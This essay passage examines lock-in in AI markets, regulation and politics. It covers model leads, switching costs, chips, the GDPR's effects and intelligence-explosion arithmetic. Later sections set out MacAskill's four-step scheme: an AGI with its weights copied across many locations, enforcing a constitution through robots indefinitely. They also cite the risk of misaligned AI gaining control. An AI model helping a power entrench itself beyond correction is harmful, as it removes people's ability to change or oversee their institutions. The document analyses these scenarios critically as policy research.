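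### Leading models do not stay ahead for long

Individual AI models show little sign of lock-in. In July 2026, Epoch AI published figures on how long each model had stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until the end of June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for 98 days.

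The companies are less interchangeable than these figures suggest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Of the six longest leads that Epoch lists, five belong to OpenAI models. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small, as a change of leader, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Even so, a company that stops improving its models loses the lead within months.

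Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a customer can fall behind by leaving a leading company. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026, up from three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. For the four-month figure, an open model had caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

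The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. This is close to the stricter figure. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't release all of their strongest models. A company that finds software vulnerabilities would lose a lot by falling back to a model half a year behind, but one that summarises insurance claims would barely notice.

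Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so companies are under pressure to keep improving their models or to offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software. Any lasting hold on customers is therefore more likely to come from integration than from the model itself.

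### Enterprise contracts

Companies that buy AI upgrade their models much more often than they change suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed business users for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier, 23 per cent had changed nothing, and 11 per cent had switched supplier.

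Yet market shares changed a lot. Menlo, which has a financial interest in Anthropic as an investor, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 per cent. The two findings are compatible because most of the spending in such a fast-growing market is new, so a company can lose half its share while keeping nearly all of its customers.

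This resembles Arthur's assumption that people choose on arrival and then stay. It also suggests that market shares could become harder to change later. Once most businesses have chosen a supplier, fewer new customers will arrive, and a rival will have to win over those who have already built their software and trained their staff around someone else's product.

Many large buyers protect themselves by using several suppliers. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent said their companies used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Some do so because different models are good at different jobs. Arthur similarly explains that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient but the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Another reason to use several suppliers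 is that government action can make a model unavailable. Any business that relied entirely on Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it in June 2026, when export controls took it off the market.

Customers of AI models clearly face switching costs, but the market as a whole is not locked in. The risk is greatest for customers whose AI agents carry out long chains of work. A model that answers questions may take an afternoon of testing to replace, but replacing one that runs a claims department means checking hundreds of steps that staff have adjusted to suit that model.

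### Interfaces and agent protocols

Common interfaces make switching easier. Many model developers accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code. For agents, the main standard is the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support within six months. In December 2025, Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which oversees shared software projects.

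Puffert explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. Similarly, each tool that supports the protocol makes it more useful to every model, and each model that supports it gives developers more reason to build tools for it. This is the strongest case of increasing returns among the AI products that customers deal with directly, and a rival protocol without connections to existing tools would struggle.

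There is probably some lock-in to the protocol, but no single supplier owns it, and customers depend less on any one company than they would with a proprietary system. The main danger is that poor design choices will persist. For instance, the protocol had no standard way to check whether a user was authorised to connect until its developers added one in March 2025. A change like that gets harder as more organisations have to update their systems at the same time.

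A company can also lock customers in while keeping the protocol open. For example, users who switch assistants may lose a valuable memory of their past conversations, because no protocol for connecting tools requires the company to provide that memory in a form a competitor's assistant can use.

### Model architectures

Almost all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The increasing returns are on the developers' side, since customers don't care which design a model uses. Engineers know how to train transformers, chip designers optimise for them, and software libraries make them run fast. Even a design that is better in principle has to compete with nearly a decade of this work.

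Developers have still moved away from the original transformer design where they saw a benefit. In late 2025, IBM and Alibaba released models that combine the transformer's attention mechanism with methods that process long texts with less computation. A hybrid is a good way around the barrier to switching in Arthur's model, because it changes only some parts of the design, so developers can keep using most of their existing tools and skills.

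Training methods have changed faster. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best models' scores on the Epoch AI index have risen more than twice as fast as those of models without this ability. Every major developer has adopted the approach.

The transformer is dominant, but it is hard to say whether it is locked in. As with QWERTY, showing lock-in would require a clearly better alternative that developers are failing to adopt. Nobody has demonstrated one at the scale of the largest models, and trying would be expensive. A better design could therefore exist but remain untested, as in the example where A won because B never got its first three adopters.

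### Chips and their software

Nvidia's position in chips looks much more like lock-in. Since 2007 it has offered CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general computing, and researchers have written a huge amount of AI code for it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. AMD, its closest rival in graphics chips, had data-centre revenue of $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, including sales of ordinary processors.

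Nvidia's chips are very good, so its revenue alone doesn't prove that customers are stuck. Better evidence is which customers have turned to other chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's. The same month, OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that will draw six gigawatts of power in total.

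Smaller companies are locked in by switching costs that large ones can easily afford. Suppose that moving to another chip costs $200 million in engineering work and cuts a company's chip bill by 10 per cent. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips recovers the cost in less than three months. A company that spends $20 million a year saves only $2 million a year, so it would need ten years to recover the cost even if its move cost only $20 million.

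Nvidia's customers may not be locked in forever. Programmers increasingly write in frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run on several kinds of chip, and AI systems that write code could make the remaining work of switching chips much cheaper. If so, fast AI progress would weaken Nvidia's hold on its customers, even though Nvidia has profited most from that progress. For now, the frontier AI companies have workable alternatives to Nvidia, but most other buyers can use those alternatives only by renting them from a cloud provider.

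### Data centres

The cloud computing market is concentrated, though less so than the chip market. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of the market worldwide, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Ordinary business customers find it slow and costly to move large amounts of data from one provider to another.

The frontier companies have moved between cloud providers more freely. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By November, OpenAI had committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, and had also signed a very large contract with Oracle. Using several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them, but the Amazon contract runs for seven years. If each leader held the top position among models for the median of seven weeks, that position would change hands about fifty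 times during the contract.

Data centres also last longer than any other physical part of the industry. The chips inside need replacing every few years, but the buildings, power lines and grid connections can be used for decades. In some places developers wait years for a large grid connection, so a company that already has one has an advantage that a rival can't match just by building a better model.

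The location and ownership of computing power are the main things that become hard to change. A data centre can run a new company's model as easily as an old one's if the owner is willing to rent out capacity. But an owner that also develops models may prefer to keep the best capacity for itself, and a government that wants the computing power will have to negotiate with whoever controls the site.

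## How institutions get locked in, with and without regulation

An institution is a rule or an organisation that determines who may do what, such as a licensing board, a patent system or a company's terms of service. Replacing one doesn't require rebuilding physical infrastructure. Institutions last because some people gain from them, and because those who would prefer something else can't agree on an alternative or lack the power to impose it.

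Supporters and opponents of regulation both worry about this kind of lock-in, and each side thinks that the other's policy causes it.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have written sensible rules about smog, and by the time people understood smog, they had built cities around the car.

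Fast progress can make the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology's harms become clear after three years and it becomes entrenched after ten. Legislators then have seven years in which they know enough to act and can still do so easily. If everything happens four times faster, they have 21 months, which is less than the two years that even a quick legislature might need. And some harms don't show up sooner when adoption is faster. It will take years to find out whether junior doctors who rely on AI become worse senior doctors. If that still takes three years while entrenchment takes two and a half, legislators will learn of the harm six months after the technology is entrenched.

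*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that the EU's early rules may be premature and may commit institutions to a path that doesn't fit how AI develops. Some of the paper's main concerns, such as military uses and the concentration of power, fall outside the EU's AI Act, so a law can come too early for some purposes and still be too late for others.

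Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than regulating as early as possible. In practice, this means watching for errors and keeping alternatives available. This is hard for free markets as well as regulators, because someone has to pay to keep the alternatives going while most customers want the leading product.

### People who defend the existing terms

Entrenchment can also be political. Jedlička expects AI to create a large group of people whose livelihoods depend on its continued expansion, including employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure builders. Together with the entrepreneurs, these "AI-loyalists" could become a rich and powerful bloc that defends the existing order. They could do this without conspiring, because an electrician who wires data centres and a consultant who installs AI agents both have obvious reasons to vote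 against a rule that would halve their work. Opposition to such a rule may grow from a few lobbyists in the first year to millions of voters by the tenth.

Where there is no law, companies set some of the rules themselves, such as what an assistant will refuse to discuss and whether a user who loses an account can appeal. Jedlička argues that early choices about training data and model behaviour can leave lasting traces in later models, which he calls "foundational imprints". One of his examples is Grok, which its maker xAI advertised as an "anti-woke" chatbot. He thinks such choices matter so much partly because power is concentrated and the environment is highly unregulated.

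In another of his examples, however, some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with binding state rules on content. Regulation may therefore change who leaves the imprint without preventing it.

The main reply to the argument about vested interests is that the losers organise too, a point Jedlička makes himself. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, mostly without lasting success. But the people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The cancellations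 show that the industry can't yet build wherever it wants, but they are weak evidence that the public can change its direction, because a developer can often build elsewhere.

### Turning a surge of power into a lasting rule

A stronger version of the argument comes from economics. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power is what political institutions give people, such as a vote, a veto or a seat on a regulator's board. De facto power is what a group can get in practice, whatever the law says, because it has money, weapons or the ability to bring a country to a halt. Technology companies use de facto power when they threaten to withdraw their services from a whole region during negotiations, a tactic that the Centre for Future Generations says they have used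 repeatedly.

De facto power often doesn't last. A crowd that could overthrow the government this year may have gone home by next year, and the government could then break a promise to lower taxes. The crowd does better to demand the vote, which will still give it influence after the threat of revolt has faded. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson explain the extension of the franchise in nineteenth-century Britain this way. The new institutions then affect who gets rich, and wealth brings more de facto power, so a brief advantage can have effects for generations.

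Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to AI in a single sentence. They suggest that when technology changes quickly, the de facto power of a country's political leaders might spike for a while, and that the leaders could take control of institutions before it fell again. They use "de facto power" in the same sense as Acemoglu and Robinson, but don't cite them. The suggestion is a conjecture, not derived from their model. By their rough calibration, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by 15 per cent, but since early 2025 each point has raised it by about 9 per cent at most. The most dramatic kind of spike is therefore still hypothetical, although they think the returns are rising.

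The sentence is about politicians, but the logic also applies to companies. A company whose model will probably lose the top position within weeks has a strong reason to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage. It could seek a statute that overrides stricter state laws, a ten-year government contract or a place on the body that writes audit standards. This incentive grows as leads get shorter, which partly answers the objection that short-lived leads make lock-in unlikely.

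A surge of power may also fail to produce lasting institutions. It achieves little if it produces only a voluntary pledge or an executive order, which the next president can quickly withdraw. The surge can also go to people who weren't already powerful. In the British case it went to the crowd, which made the country more democratic.

Formal rules may also achieve less than their supporters hope. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models what happens after a reform takes de jure power away from an elite. The reform gives the elite a reason to invest more in de facto power, which can cancel some or all of the reform's effect. One possible result is a "captured democracy", which keeps its elections but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

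A made-up example shows how extra lobbying could completely cancel the effect of a reform. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and each extra million dollars of lobbying raises the chance of getting it by less than the last. The industry stops when another million would raise the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, because that is worth exactly $1 million. Say this happens at $50 million, with a 60 per cent chance of success. The legislature then gives consumer groups seats on the regulator's board, which wipes out the effect of the first $10 million. The industry responds by raising its spending to $60 million, which restores its 60 per cent chance.

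The reform would work better if it made each dollar of lobbying less effective, for instance by forcing officials to publish their meetings, or if it made the rule less valuable to the industry. Even a binding AI law might change little if companies have as much incentive and ability to influence it as before.

### The case that regulation locks in more

Many economists and policy analysts think the main danger of lock-in comes from regulation rather than its absence, because people usually make an arrangement permanent by writing it into law.

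The philosophical basis comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* that competition is useful because nobody can predict its results. There would be no point in holding a race if everyone knew who would win. Markets are similar, because nobody knows which products and methods will serve people best until rivals have tried them. A regulator who prescribes how to build a product has to assume an answer that competition hasn't found yet. The rule also stops people from trying the alternatives, so they can't produce the evidence that would show the regulator was wrong.

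AI regulation could lock in outdated methods. Some laws and bills identify dangerous models by the amount of computing power used to train them. That measure made more sense before reasoning models, which get some of their capability from computing done after training. A regulator who had required one approach to safety in 2022 would probably have chosen one that researchers now consider inadequate.

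Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned this outlook into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). People should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models. The state should intervene in advance only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and should handle other problems as they arise, through the courts and ordinary consumer law. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their product is safe. He argues that if a society bases its policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen. On this view, precaution also causes lock-in because it keeps people with the technologies they already have, and few voters notice because they don't miss medicines or tutors that were never invented.

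Regulation protects incumbents partly through fixed costs. Suppose that regular audits and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company. This is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, 2 per cent for one with $500 million and 20 per cent for one with $50 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would exempt those with revenue below $500 million. But a company with sales of $499 million then has a reason to stop growing, just when it might become a serious rival to the leaders.

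Another is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In the classic example, American aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline between 1950 and 1974 and granted none, according to Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982). An unregulated airline could hardly have kept out every newcomer for that long. Antitrust officials have a related suspicion of safety rules that AI companies propose for themselves.

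Rules can also outlast the reasons for them, because they create groups with something to lose from repeal, such as auditors, compliance officers and licensed companies. Sometimes a law locks in a lead that the market had already produced. Jedlička mentions Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The narrower gauge won, largely because it already had far more miles of line, although trains on the wider gauge had been faster in trials.

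### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best-known evidence about digital markets concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies may process personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studies the GDPR's effect on the vendors that provide websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services.

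They listed more than 27,000 sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they visited these sites as if from France, with software that recorded which vendors each site contacted. Just before enforcement, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week later it used 12.4, a drop of 15 per cent, and most of the drop happened within days of the deadline.

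Large vendors lost less than small ones. The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is vendor j's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or by 17 per cent. That is like going from 68 equal vendors to 58. In advertising, where privacy regulators had been most critical, it rose by 25 per cent, from 348 to 436.

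Google and Facebook account for the increase. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped just one of them, it kept Google in 98.9 per cent of cases. The rise was similar whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues attribute it to the websites' choices rather than their users'. A site may have thought a big vendor was better, or more likely to comply with the law. The same could easily happen in AI. A hospital that fears a fine for using an unsafe model has a reason to buy from a famous company, even if a start-up complies just as carefully.

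The effect mostly disappeared within seven months. By the end of 2018 sites used as many vendors as before, and the overall index was back to its old level. Advertising was the main exception, with an index 6.3 per cent higher than before the law. Johnson and colleagues warn that they had no clean control group, because the GDPR affects sites worldwide. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 per cent a year, so even after returning to its old level it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. The short-term results are more reliable, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have made so many sites drop vendors in the same few days.

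The market may have recovered because enforcement was weak, not because markets generally recover from regulation. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old habits once they saw that nothing happened to them. A law with real penalties might have caused more lasting concentration, or it might have pushed the large vendors to change as well. The study's evidence can't distinguish between these possibilities.

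Other work supports the critics of the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues report that Peukert and colleagues (2022), using data collected as if by an American visitor, also found higher concentration and a dominant role for Google. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to exit and that the number of new apps fell by half. The fall in new apps is arguably more worrying than a small change in market shares, since a market leader is safer when fewer competitors enter.

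There was also a small sign that the law was creating a group of businesses with an interest in defending it. The share of websites using vendors that sell privacy compliance more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from only about one in fifty.

### Which kind of lock-in is easier to undo

These studies show that regulation can favour large companies, but they don't show that it does so more than light regulation. In two markets covered by the GDPR study, nearly all of the concentration had built up before the law, under much looser rules. The concentration index was already 4,116 for visitor statistics, where Google Analytics was dominant, and 4,251 for social media. American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500. The law added 239 points in visitor statistics and 161 in social media.

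Thierer's proposal depends on being able to deal with problems later, which the Collingridge dilemma puts in doubt. The proposal works well for a photo app that people can delete, but less well for a system that runs a country's benefit payments, because the government can't switch that system off while it decides what to do. Hayek's argument is also limited, because competition reveals what customers will pay for, and the victim of a cyberattack is often not a customer of the company whose model made the attack possible. Competition also stops leading to new discoveries once the winning company can keep everyone else out of the market.

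Supporters of regulation can also point out that it need not be permanent. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed a few years later, so even a badly captured regulator can be abolished. Legislators can also write an end date into a law, as the sponsors of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act did for its audit duties. An end date shifts the burden of winning a new vote from a rule's opponents to its defenders.

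Lock-in by a private monopoly ends differently from lock-in by statute. A newcomer can undermine a monopoly without anyone's permission, though it is unlikely to succeed if it needs data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Competition cannot remove a statute, but a legislature can repeal it with one vote, whereas millions of customers who depend on the same supplier have no such way to leave together. Repeal is still unlikely if a few companies each gain a lot from the law and everyone else loses a little.

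It is hard to say whether institutions in general get locked in more often with regulation or without it, because researchers can't count the products that nobody invented or the rules that lobbyists prevented. For AI, the cases against permanent licensing and against waiting until the harm is obvious both seem strong. Temporary rules with a size threshold avoid some of the problems of both, if legislators let them expire.

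### How AGI could make an institution last

Captured regulators and private monopolies usually weaken over decades because their defenders retire, their successors disagree, and rivals find ways around them. AGI might remove many of these causes of change.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a single dominant power, which could be a government, an alliance or a company. It wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. He describes four steps:

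1. Align. The dominant power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Empower. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when its meaning is unclear. These systems would also stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
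3. Copy. It stores the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Re-check. The AI systems that do the enforcing will learn from experience, and their goals may shift. From time to time, the dominant power reloads the original AGI to check that they still hold to the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the American constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

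The procedure would work with any constitution, including one that protects a licensing regime for AI companies forever or one that permanently bans regulating them. It also doesn't strictly require a dominant power. MacAskill thinks that a single country could do this within its own borders, and that two countries could do it with a treaty. The two countries would need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty, which would take big advances in reading an AI system's goals from its weights. Both might want such a treaty to avoid the losses from conflict.

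Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how an institution might prevent drift. The institution could frequently reset the AI systems that do routine work to a thoroughly tested state. For important decisions, it could ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, a majority vote among three would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and among eleven about once in 3,400 decisions. These figures hold only if the systems' errors are independent. If all eleven had inherited the same misunderstanding from their training, they would all make the same mistake.

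The first step is the most likely to fail, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could find an adequate method given enough time and effort, partly because developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, which they can't do with a human general. They add that if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem, the result will probably be a world that misaligned AI systems control, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

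Whoever explains a case to the AGI during re-checking could also influence its verdict, since an AGI from 2040 would need a lot of explanation before it could rule on a dispute in 2540. The three authors suggest waking several copies, informing them in different ways and letting them argue. A very cautious institution might go further and forbid any line of thought that could change its values, or stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases came up. But if it stopped progress too early, it might never be able to leave Earth, in which case it would end when the planet did.

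### Doubts about permanence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could feasibly last for millions of years, not that this is likely. Even the feasibility claim depends on a large condition, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They allow that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goal its own creators could never change. They also allow that most people might reach similar views about what is good after thinking for long enough, in which case it would matter less who acted first.

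They allow that values might also settle without any special effort if technology stopped producing upheavals, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems served all goals equally cheaply and well. This is a reason to worry about lock-in even for people who are sure that nobody would carry out the four steps.

MacAskill goes further and thinks lasting effects from events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely. His main reason is that people in power have often tried to entrench themselves, from the medieval crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to do so as well as an ideological one. This history shows that many rulers would try, but it is weaker evidence that they would succeed, because most of those regimes are gone.

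Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. He later described lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*, and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Karnofsky says past emperors couldn't keep things as they were because they died, new generations replaced the old, no government could watch everything in its territory, and droughts and diseases upset their plans. He thinks technology could remove all of these obstacles, especially in a society of digital people, meaning computer simulations of human minds. Such people needn't age, and whoever controlled the computers could restore an earlier copy whenever something changed.

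Even a government with perfect control at home can face an attack from abroad, and better technology helps the attackers too. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson had criticised Karnofsky on this point. As Karnofsky relays it, rivalry between societies would continue to change the world, and population growth would eventually fill it with beings who have to work almost constantly to survive.

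Karnofsky accepts that competition might continue, but gives several reasons why it might not. The first developer of AI that automates research could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress in a few months and win the competition outright. The major powers could divide up space between them and agree not to attack one another. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to conquer. The first reason depends on how fast AI progress becomes, and the other two are guesses about treaties and technologies that don't exist.

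He also points out that endless competition could have a predictable result. If the hardest-working and most aggressive beings always win, an observer could predict much of what the galaxy will look like. This would count as lock-in under the definition based on uncertainty, even though no ruler or law had lasted. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent government than against a settled future.

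Karnofsky concedes that a government which could lock in its society might choose not to. But he thinks the odds favour lock-in over a long enough time, because an open society has many chances to lock itself in and a locked-in one may have no chance to open up again. If an open society has a 2 per cent chance each decade of locking itself in, and there is no way back, the chance that it is still open after a thousand years is only 13 per cent. But if a locked-in society has even a 1 per cent chance each decade of opening up again, the society will be open about a third of the time in the long run. So the argument holds only if the chance of escape is almost zero, which no institution has come close to achieving so far.

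## How a temporary lead could become lasting power

To lock in a whole society, someone would need far more power than the people who might stop them. No AI company or government has that today. The top model changes every few weeks, and open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. But a short lead could still become decisive, meaning large enough that the leader can prevent rivals from ever catching up. This could happen if the lead grows, or if the leader uses it to take something that rivals can't take back.

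### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months and a follower is always four months behind the leader. The leader is then twice as capable as the follower for as long as the growth continues, so a constant lag never gives the leader a decisive lead. If capability grew by a fixed amount each month instead, the ratio of their capabilities would shrink towards 1.

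The result changes if growth is faster than exponential and heads for a vertical rise, a date at which the curve would go straight up. In the simplest case, capability is inversely proportional to m, the number of months left before that date. The follower has the capability that the leader had four months ago, so the leader's advantage is (m + 4) / m:

| Months before the vertical rise | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
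|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 17 |

The follower is only four months behind throughout, but four months of progress are worth more and more.

Real growth has to level off eventually. The leader would reach the limit first, the follower would reach it four months later, and the ratio between them would fall back to 1. So accelerating growth makes the leader far stronger than anyone else for perhaps a few months. To make the lead decisive, it would have to use those months to stop its rivals or to gain something they couldn't get later.

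A vertical rise may also be hard to achieve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it depends on the generation time, which is how long AI systems take to help build the next, better generation. However much each generation improves on the last, the curve can't become vertical unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential yet never becomes vertical, which is enough to widen a lead. Suppose each round takes three months. The first round doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. A leader one round ahead would be twice as capable as the follower after three months, 16 times as capable after a year, and 256 times as capable after two years.

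These ratios depend on the choice of scale. METR's time horizon has been doubling, but Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a four-month lag is always a gap of about five points. Nobody knows how either measure translates into money or military strength.

### When AI research would accelerate itself

Growth could accelerate in this way if AI systems did the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out the condition for this. It considers a company that has a fixed number of chips and uses AI systems for all of its research. If the company's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But by then the easiest improvements have been made, so each further one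 takes more work.

Whether AI research accelerates itself depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and it accelerates only if r is above 1.

In the formula that Chan and colleagues use, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

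A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r.

They take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

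Suppose a follower went through the same process four months later. The leader's software would be almost twice as efficient as the follower's at the start and about 17 times as efficient after 17 months.

The estimates of r are not very reliable. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude proxy. Computing power also grew quickly in the period they studied, so they may have credited software with gains that came from having more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including those could raise r. The formula also breaks down after about 19 months, when it would reach infinity.

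In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the same condition and finds the evidence inconclusive, but strong enough to justify preparing. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching humans.

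Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, when people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research, or growth in software efficiency divided by growth in research input. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- How strongly capabilities respond to software efficiency. Epoch AI's data suggest about 6.5.
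- How strongly research effort responds to capabilities. This has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is where their threshold of 15 per cent per index point comes from.

Evidence on the last of these is very weak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

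Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. In a 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research, since experiments still have to wait for chips.

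The companies' other figures have similar problems. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, but code can grow much faster than useful discoveries. It also reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, though it used its own models to rate that work. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, but didn't give the starting share.

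The two papers agree that AI research has not reached the threshold. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close. They also list obstacles, of which computing power may be the most serious. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, would also keep the generation time from falling towards zero.

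Acceleration might instead come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency. AI might improve the code quickly, but it can at most double that efficiency, and further progress then depends on other parts of the system. Such a spurt could still put one company ahead of another for a while. In a 2025 study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which includes better software, would triple its pace by 2029. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave it 8 per cent. So a rapidly widening lead is a serious possibility, but it would be a mistake to assume one.

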